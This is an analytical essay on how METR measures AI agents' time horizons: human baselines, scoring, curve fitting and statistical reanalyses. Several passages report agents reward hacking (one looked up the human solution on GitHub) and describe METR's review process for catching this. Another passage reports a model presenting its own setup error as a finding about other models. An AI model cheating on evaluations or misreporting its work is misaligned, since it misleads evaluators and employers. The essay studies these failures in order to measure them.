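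Errors from timing only a few people per task tend to cancel out, because a horizon is estimated from well over a hundred tasks. If one task looks too long because its baseliners were slow, another is likely to look too short. This is why ErnestScribbler's confidence intervals widened by only 14%. But recruiting through contacts could introduce an error that doesn't average out. If people who know METR's staff are generally faster than other engineers, every human time will be too short, and hiring more of them won't fix it.

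METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals but doesn't claim that they represent all software engineers. The comparison with maintainers shows that even skilled professionals work at widely different speeds. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small and the times may be skewed, and suggest selecting baseliners more rigorously in future work. They also tried using only the fastest or only the slowest baseline for each task, and say their results were largely robust to changes like this.

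Witkin also objects to paying people by the hour, because slower workers earn more in a study meant to measure how long work takes. The bonuses partly correct for this. In the earlier example, a contractor earning $80 an hour could make another $80 by spending an extra hour on the task, but would risk losing the $160 bonus for being fastest. But a contractor with little chance of being fastest loses almost nothing by going slowly.

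Kwa and colleagues worried more about people giving up too soon than working too slowly. Slow work makes the measured human times longer, while giving up makes them shorter because people who give up are left out. METR could use its recordings to look for slow work, but Witkin offers no evidence of how common it was. A better study could pay a fixed fee for each task or recruit people with no connection to METR, then see whether the times change.

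### Reporting standards

Researchers have begun to set standards for what a study should disclose about its human baselines. One of the most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues showing that AI developers often say a model is "above human average" without explaining how expert the people in the comparison were.

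Under STREAM, a report should describe how the researchers found their baseliners, how well the baseliners did, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the researchers got them to do their best. If there was no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, say that much of it also applies to tests in areas such as cybersecurity. Two of them work at METR, so STREAM is not an entirely independent standard for judging METR's practice.

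METR meets most of these requirements. It describes its baseliners' experience and education, publishes their success rates, and explains how it paid and instructed them. It notes differences between the human and AI tests, such as the AI tools that people could use on RE-Bench, and explains how it estimates human completion times for tasks without a successful baseline. Many AI developers disclose less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and left out a few.

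Reporting on human baselines still has gaps. Kwa and colleagues give two different totals for the attempts on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler also needed more data from METR to check whether stronger baseliners had done the harder tasks. STREAM's criteria don't include that information. They cover only how well researchers report a test, not how good the test is, so a study that timed one person per task could meet all of them.

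### Estimating human times from AI results

METR's baselines for its first suite took 2,529 hours of work, and every new set of long tasks needs many more hours. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this work by estimating how long a task takes people based on which AI models can complete it.

Their method comes from educational testing, where examiners judge how hard a question is from which students get it right. BRIDGE gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, *b*. It also gives each task a value, *a*, for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of success is

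P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises as the model becomes more able. Liu and colleagues fit all the abilities and difficulties at once to a large table of successes and failures from several benchmarks. Only about half of the model-task pairs had a result, but the estimated difficulties hardly changed when they removed half of those results.

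At this stage the difficulties are just numbers on a scale, so Liu and colleagues converted them into minutes using METR's tasks, which already had human times. They found that the logarithm of human time rises in roughly a straight line with difficulty, and the line accounts for 81% of the variation. Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. If a task takes people 30 minutes, one that is a point harder should take about 68 minutes, and one two points harder about two and a half hours.

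They then tested the conversion on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's times rose with the annotators' categories and matched them better than times two leading AI models guessed from the task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, 92.3% of BRIDGE's times were between half and twice the time taken by the first competitors to solve each problem. But BRIDGE accounted for only 45% of the variation in the competitors' times. Contest winners are also a different standard from METR's contractors, so the close match in minutes may be partly luck.

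BRIDGE assumes that tasks that are hard for AI also take people a long time, which can be wrong. No agent managed to add comments to the ten files in METR's own code, so BRIDGE would give this task a long human time, although a maintainer needed less than five minutes. The earlier finding that the price of freelance programming jobs didn't predict AI success is another reason for caution.

BRIDGE also assumes a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. The relationship was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people very different amounts of time are about equally hard for AI, so AI results are of little use for estimating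 human time. BRIDGE's good overall fit can hide this because METR's tasks cover a far wider range of lengths.

Liu and colleagues found that horizons double about every six months. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although they present it as independent. They used new AI results from several other benchmarks, but converted difficulty into minutes with METR's human times. If METR has underestimated how long its long tasks take because so many people failed them, BRIDGE will underestimate how long such tasks take too.

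BRIDGE also cannot replace baselines for the hardest tasks. If every model fails a task, the results don't show how hard it is. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis for this reason. To extend its suite beyond what current models can do, METR would still need to time people or estimate how long they would take.

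## Deciding whether the AI succeeded

Once METR has a human time for a task, it runs the AI agent on the task several times, and a program usually marks each run as a success or a failure. When METR had people review code that had passed such automated tests, the reviewers rejected much of it, so a model's success rate depends heavily on who or what judges its work.

### Pass marks and repeated runs

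METR now gives an agent six separate runs at each task. Each run has limits on time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Many tasks have a right answer, so the scoring program only has to check whether the agent found it.

Other tasks produce a score, such as the speed of a program, so METR has to choose a pass mark, like the average human score it uses on RE-Bench. Turning scores into passes and failures lets METR fit one success curve to every kind of task, but it loses information. If the pass mark is to make a program 30 times faster, an agent that makes it 29 times faster fails, just like one that breaks it. An agent that makes it 100 times faster gets no extra credit. A small improvement can therefore take a model from failing nearly every run to passing nearly every run. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so much better on RE-Bench than Opus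 4.5.

METR repeats each task because an agent may solve it once and fail the next time. Six runs still give only a rough estimate of the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of success will get exactly three successes in six runs less than a third of the time. These errors tend to cancel out over a large suite of tasks, but more runs can't make up for having few long tasks.

### Runs that exploit the test

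Agents sometimes get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this after each evaluation. AI models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and settle the final scores. In METR's tests of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

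METR usually counts a run in which the agent cheated as a failure. In one 2025 study it left such runs out instead, after finding that the agent had looked up the human solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. If an agent succeeds honestly in three of six runs, cheats in one and fails in two, its success rate is 50% under METR's usual rule, 60% if the cheating run is left out, and 67% if that run counts as a success.

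Counting cheating as failure makes sense from an employer's point of view, because the work didn't get done. But it can understate a model's ability, since the agent might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Cheating that reviewers miss can overstate that ability.

### Code that passes its tests

An AI can pass the tests without cheating and still produce poor work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with expert grading of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to fix each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. For the automatic scoring, METR used tests that the maintainers had written for their own fixes and kept those tests hidden from the agent.

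The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions, each to a different issue. None was good enough to add to the project as it stood, including the four that had passed every test. The table gives the share of solutions with each kind of problem:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 solutions) | Passed the tests (4 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
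| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these five problems. For the four that passed, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the job, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole issue. The agent had therefore saved some work, though METR calls these estimates very rough.

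The issues don't seem to have been unusually hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so it should succeed a little less than half the time on tasks averaging 1.3 hours, and its 38% success rate fits that well. Its results looked much worse only when people read the code.

Fifteen solutions are too few to show that the agent could never produce acceptable code. If 18% of its solutions were acceptable, a sample of 15 would still contain none about one time in 20. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and stricter standards than most software projects. METR also used a basic agent, which might have done better with examples of what the projects required. METR didn't grade human solutions the same way, so the study can't show how often a skilled programmer's solutions would also have been unacceptable.

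### Would maintainers accept it?

METR filled that gap with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 changes by people. METR didn't tell them which changes were by AI and which were by people.

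The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, yet the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. They thought the average human change was about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejected changes were probably nearly good enough. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks.

METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR reported a score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

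The adjustment rests on only 47 human changes. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human work could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. But even at 55%, the gap between the maintainers and the tests would be more than 15 points.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found only one issue where the tests had rejected acceptable work. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so the problem could be worse in other benchmarks.

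The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. They rejected others mainly because the code, though it worked, was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Yet GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so an employer who looked only at test scores would have thought the two models about equally useful.

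The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code despite these results. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The size of the job probably matters too. The human solutions in this study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study, where METR found no acceptable AI solutions.

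If newer models are improving faster at passing tests than at the work itself, time horizons will make progress look too fast. The evidence that this is happening is weak. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

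### Work that has no tests

Nobody can write a test for some of the work that matters most to forecasters, such as choosing a research direction. In November 2026, along with new time horizons, METR published results on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

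METR also found that models had improved at designing tests. It rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. Newsroom America gives no sample sizes or human scores, so the results don't show how far the models were behind people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

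In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results with a rubric, a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

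A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who didn't check the setup could have drawn the wrong conclusion from work that was mostly done properly.

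Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects.

No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a company drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always appear to fall short on those that remain.

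### Grading whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much larger pieces of work. They took the main question from a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer, and asked the agent to answer it and write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

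The researchers did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate computing budget. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave one paper a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question before the study expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of errors. But the agents lacked judgment about research. They started with sensible ideas, some of them close to the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets and gave up when the first results were poor. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours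 but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the reviewers listed the serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to redo the research. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw almost all the same failures.

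The graders may have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the question in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. But some of the faults were objective. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was enough to get them rejected without a review. The low grades for these two papers are therefore believable, though two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at research.

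### Cost, bias and AI graders

Expert grading is too slow to replace automatic scoring. At half an hour per run, grading the 1,000 runs METR uses to test one model would take one person about three months of full-time work. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took days.

Bias is easier to deal with, because researchers can hide who did the work and mix in work by people, as METR did with the SWE-bench maintainers. Without the human changes for comparison, METR would have put the gap between the tests and the maintainers at 35 points instead of 24.

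Experts also disagree with each other. Lee notes that people in real workplaces may not agree on whether a task was done well. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. One expert's verdict on a piece of work is therefore weak evidence, unless the work is clearly good or bad.

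AI graders would be much cheaper, but so far they have been unreliable. The Center for AI Safety tried them on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that people normally grade. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the AI grader ranked the AI models correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. A grader had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws, and AI agents are still bad at using such software.

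AI reviewers were harsher in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The reviewer built into the agent's setup never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewer recognized bad research or would have rejected good research too.

A practical compromise is to score every run automatically and have experts grade a random sample of the passes. If a model passes 50% of its runs and experts accept 60 out of 100 sampled passes, its success rate is closer to 30%. Researchers would need a new sample for each model and each kind of work, because models with nearly the same test score can produce work of very different quality.

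## Turning passes and failures into a time horizon

After METR marks every run as a pass or a failure, it fits a curve to these results to estimate each agent's time horizon. For the strongest agents, the time horizon depends a good deal on how METR fits the curve, because these agents fail few of the suite's tasks.

### The success curve

METR's formula assumes that an agent's chance of success, P, depends only on the task's human time, *t*. Kwa and colleagues define it as

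P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 0.5. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

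P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^β

If β is 1, an agent has a 67% chance of completing a task half as long as its horizon and a 33% chance of completing one twice as long as its horizon. With a smaller β, the chance of success falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

Solving the same equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β).

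In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Putting both figures into the equation gives a β of about 0.6, and the curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 4 hours | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
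| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.44 to 1 | 30% |

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans cuts the AI's odds of success by about a third. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the prediction for a 48-hour task depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Fitting the curve

METR finds *h* and β by maximum likelihood. Any pair of values gives a probability for each pass and failure that METR observed, and METR picks the pair that makes the whole set of results most probable. To do this, it maximizes the following sum over all tasks:

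Σ w [S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P)]

Here S is the share of the agent's runs that succeeded, and P is the chance of success that the curve predicts. METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight, *w*, of 1/√*n*. METR found that leaving out the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

Because the sum uses logarithms, an unexpected result has a large effect. A failure lowers the sum by 0.69 if the agent's chance of success on the curve was 50%, but by 6.9 if it was 99.9%.

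Kwa and colleagues also tried using the agents' scores directly instead of turning them into passes and failures. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They think the higher figure is an overestimate, because on most tasks averaging half the available points is easier than matching a person's performance half the time.

The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so changing one part of it changes the rest. If a new model does better on very long tasks and the same on everything else, the best fit may be a flatter curve, which lowers the model's 80% horizon even though it hasn't become worse at anything. In the January 2026 note on the method's limits, Kwa wrote that a more flexible curve would be better. METR hadn't used one partly because it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and partly because its full analysis already involves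 about 300,000 fits.

### Confidence intervals

Most of those fits are for the confidence intervals, which METR calculates by bootstrapping. It builds many new task suites from the real one and fits a curve to each. For each suite, METR draws task families at random, and can draw the same family more than once. It then draws tasks from each family and runs from each task in the same way. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

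If METR drew every task separately instead of drawing whole families, similar tasks would count as independent evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

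The intervals are wide mainly because the number of tasks is limited, rather than because of luck in individual runs. When METR (2026) changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other. Across the five models, the largest differences between the two systems were about a third, which is small compared with an interval whose upper end is 11 times its lower end.

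Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves, because every model attempts the same tasks. If the suite's four-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, horizons near that length will be too long, but the ratios between them will change less. This is why Kwa and colleagues could estimate the doubling time to within about 19% (207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240) even though each horizon was uncertain by about a factor of two.

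METR's intervals don't cover every source of error. They treat the human times as exact and assume that the curve has the right shape.

### Failures on easy tasks

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures can distort the whole curve. A steep curve would give such failures almost no probability, so fitting the data produces a flatter one. For a strong model, the flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length than the steep curve would, and to 50% at a longer one.

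METR measured this effect in a March 2026 analysis by counting every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

These figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9, which would lower the predicted success rate on a 48-hour task from 30% to about 17%. A few failures on tasks that take minutes can therefore nearly double the predicted success rate on a task this long.

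Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. Weaker models fail many of the longer tasks, which limits how far the long end of the curve can move.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times probably make the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, because the times recorded for METR's longest tasks tend to be too high. These errors also mix easy and hard tasks at each recorded length, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

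METR estimated the effect in two ways. It first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which suggests that a few badly overestimated tasks were not the main reason for their long horizons.

The other method, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizons change, and uses the trend to estimate what they would be with no error. For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that doubling the error in the data would multiply the 50% horizon by about 1.57. Removing the error should then divide the horizon by 1.57, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours.

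This estimate is very uncertain. In METR's simulations, adding that much error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. For the strongest models, METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizon.

### The March 2026 correction

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. Its software had been subtracting a penalty, which grew with the square of β, from the sum it maximized. Statisticians often use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a fit from following random variation too closely. But METR concluded it had no good reason to push the slopes toward zero.

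The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the old figures were up to 25% higher than the corrected ones. For example, a 20% cut would reduce a 10-hour horizon to eight hours.

The mistake made the curves too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so its flattened curve has to stay high across most task lengths and falls to 50% only at a much longer length than it should. A weak model fails most of the suite, so its curve has to stay low and reaches 50% at too short a length. The mistake therefore made progress look somewhat faster than it was. It also generally lowered models' 80% horizons.

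METR's earlier results contain this mistake, including the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 and the January 2026 comparison of the old and new suites, but the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 does not. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues tested different amounts of regularization and found that the long-run trend hardly changed. By 2026, the best models were close to the limit of the suite, and their horizons had become more sensitive to choices like this.

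### Other curves

In its March 2026 analysis, METR tried 11 other ways of relating success to human time. One used the same slope for every AI model. Another kept the usual formula but multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. A third used a Weibull curve, which comes from the statistics of survival times. Others dropped the formula and averaged or smoothed the results of tasks of similar length.

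For Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the longest 80% horizon was about twice the shortest. The table shows four of the results, before and after using SIMEX to adjust for errors in human times. The unadjusted figures are approximate because most of them are derived from METR's adjusted figures and percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, adjusted | 80% horizon | 80%, adjusted |
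|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Predictions multiplied by 0.995 | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

METR used cross-validation to see which curve predicted best. For each task family, it fitted the curve to a model's results on the other families, then predicted how the model would do on the one left out. The curve with the same slope for all models had the smallest errors on both of METR's measures, but several others, including the standard curve and the Weibull, were about equally good.

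This suggests that the differences in slope between models are mostly random, which is a good reason to prefer the shared slope. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about eight hours. But a shared slope makes every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about a fifth on these figures, so the 80% horizon would add no information about how models differ.

The effects of these choices can also add up. With the standard curve, but only private tasks and an adjustment for errors in human times, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half of METR's published 12 hours. That is still just within the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee reported. Most of the alternatives METR tried also lowered recent models' 50% horizons, so 12 hours is probably too high.

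### Item-response theory

METR's formula is a simplified form of item-response theory, a method from educational testing that BRIDGE also uses. METR uses the logarithm of human time as each task's difficulty, while BRIDGE estimates difficulty from AI results. METR also gives a slope to each AI model instead of each task.

With this simplification, METR has to estimate 52 numbers for 26 AI models and 228 tasks, while BRIDGE's formula would require 482. METR can also measure each model separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the others' horizons. But METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

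Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, let difficulty vary among tasks of the same length and calculated two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it would succeed at 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because, when the average success rate is already high, very hard tasks can lower it more than easy tasks can raise it.

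Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than one minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and that METR overstated it roughly tenfold.

Kwa replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, both easy and hard. Moss accepted that the figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one.

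METR's later results support Kwa. One of the alternative methods in its March 2026 analysis smoothed success rates across tasks of similar length, without assuming how difficulty varies. It gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes, compared with 70 from the standard curve. If the standard curve overstated the marginal horizon tenfold, the smoothed figure should have been much lower.

Moss's horizon estimates may be too short because of errors in the human times. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that Moss had combined timed tasks with tasks whose length researchers had only estimated. Errors in those estimated lengths would look like real differences in difficulty. The statistician's version of the method handled the two groups separately, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's.

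### Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis

METR's formula, like BRIDGE, assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In the October 2026 study that found the relationship nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian replaced the logarithm with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve can rise steeply, rise slowly or level off, but can't fall, and it is the same for all the AI models.

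They fitted it in two ways. The simpler version treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, as METR does. The fuller version lets each task and task family be harder or easier than its length suggests. It also accounts for repeated runs of the same task, which tend to have the same result. METR's formula treats these runs as independent. If they were, an agent would have passed every run or failed every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so repeating a task adds less information than the formula assumes.

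Nguyen and Fithian compared both versions with METR's shared-slope curve, again by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. They used four measures of error, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. One measure tests the 50% horizon directly, with penalties for failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Both versions had lower error than the shared-slope curve in all 12 combinations of measure and weighting.

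Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. But for most individual models, the difference in error was too small to be sure which curve was better.

Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why the curve has this flat range. It may be flat there because people spend time reading instructions on METR's shorter tasks, and that time has little to do with how hard the task is.

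### Equal ratios and unequal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's results show that the second rise takes a much larger improvement in the model. A model that succeeds at three-minute tasks half the time needs only a modest improvement to reach 30 minutes, because the tasks in between are almost equally hard for it.

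This also makes horizons in the flat range hard to measure. When success hardly changes with task length, the point where a model's curve crosses 50% can move by many minutes if its success rate changes slightly. Saying that one model's horizon is three times as long as another's therefore means little if both horizons are in this range.

The finding undermines METR's results much less for newer models. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

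They also found that METR's chart measures general ability on these tasks well. Their fuller version gives each AI model an ability score based on its results across the whole suite. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight-line assumption averages out the flat range, so its figures rank the models well even where the minutes are wrong.

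The match depends on the flat range being a small part of the suite, and longer tasks could change that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement could add weeks to a model's horizon, and METR's formula could not reveal the problem.

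## What a horizon says about reliability

METR says that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is somewhere between one that always completes half of all two-hour tasks and never completes the others, and one that has an even chance on each task. Its example is GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

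This affects how much an employer gains by running the agent again after a failure. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, at least one of two attempts would succeed 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, a second attempt helps only on the tasks with mixed results. If it has a 50% chance of success on those, two attempts raise the share of tasks completed from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. These gains also depend on someone being able to tell which attempt worked.

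Agents are similarly consistent across the rest of the suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs had identical results. Whether an agent completes a two-hour task therefore depends more on the task than on luck in a particular run. But passing every run doesn't prove that an agent is reliable, since an agent with a 90% chance of success would pass six runs out of six about half the time.

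The 80% horizon is also an average over tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, should succeed in about 80% of attempts at tasks of that length, but it may fail some of those tasks every time.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested that success falls as tasks get longer because an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The hazard rate is the chance that something fails at a given moment if it hasn't failed already. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, which is why radioactive materials have a half-life.

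In this model, an agent's 50% horizon, *h*, is its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't reliably finish a two-day job. It has to succeed on both days, and if it has a 50% chance on each, it has only a 25% chance of finishing the job.

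Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

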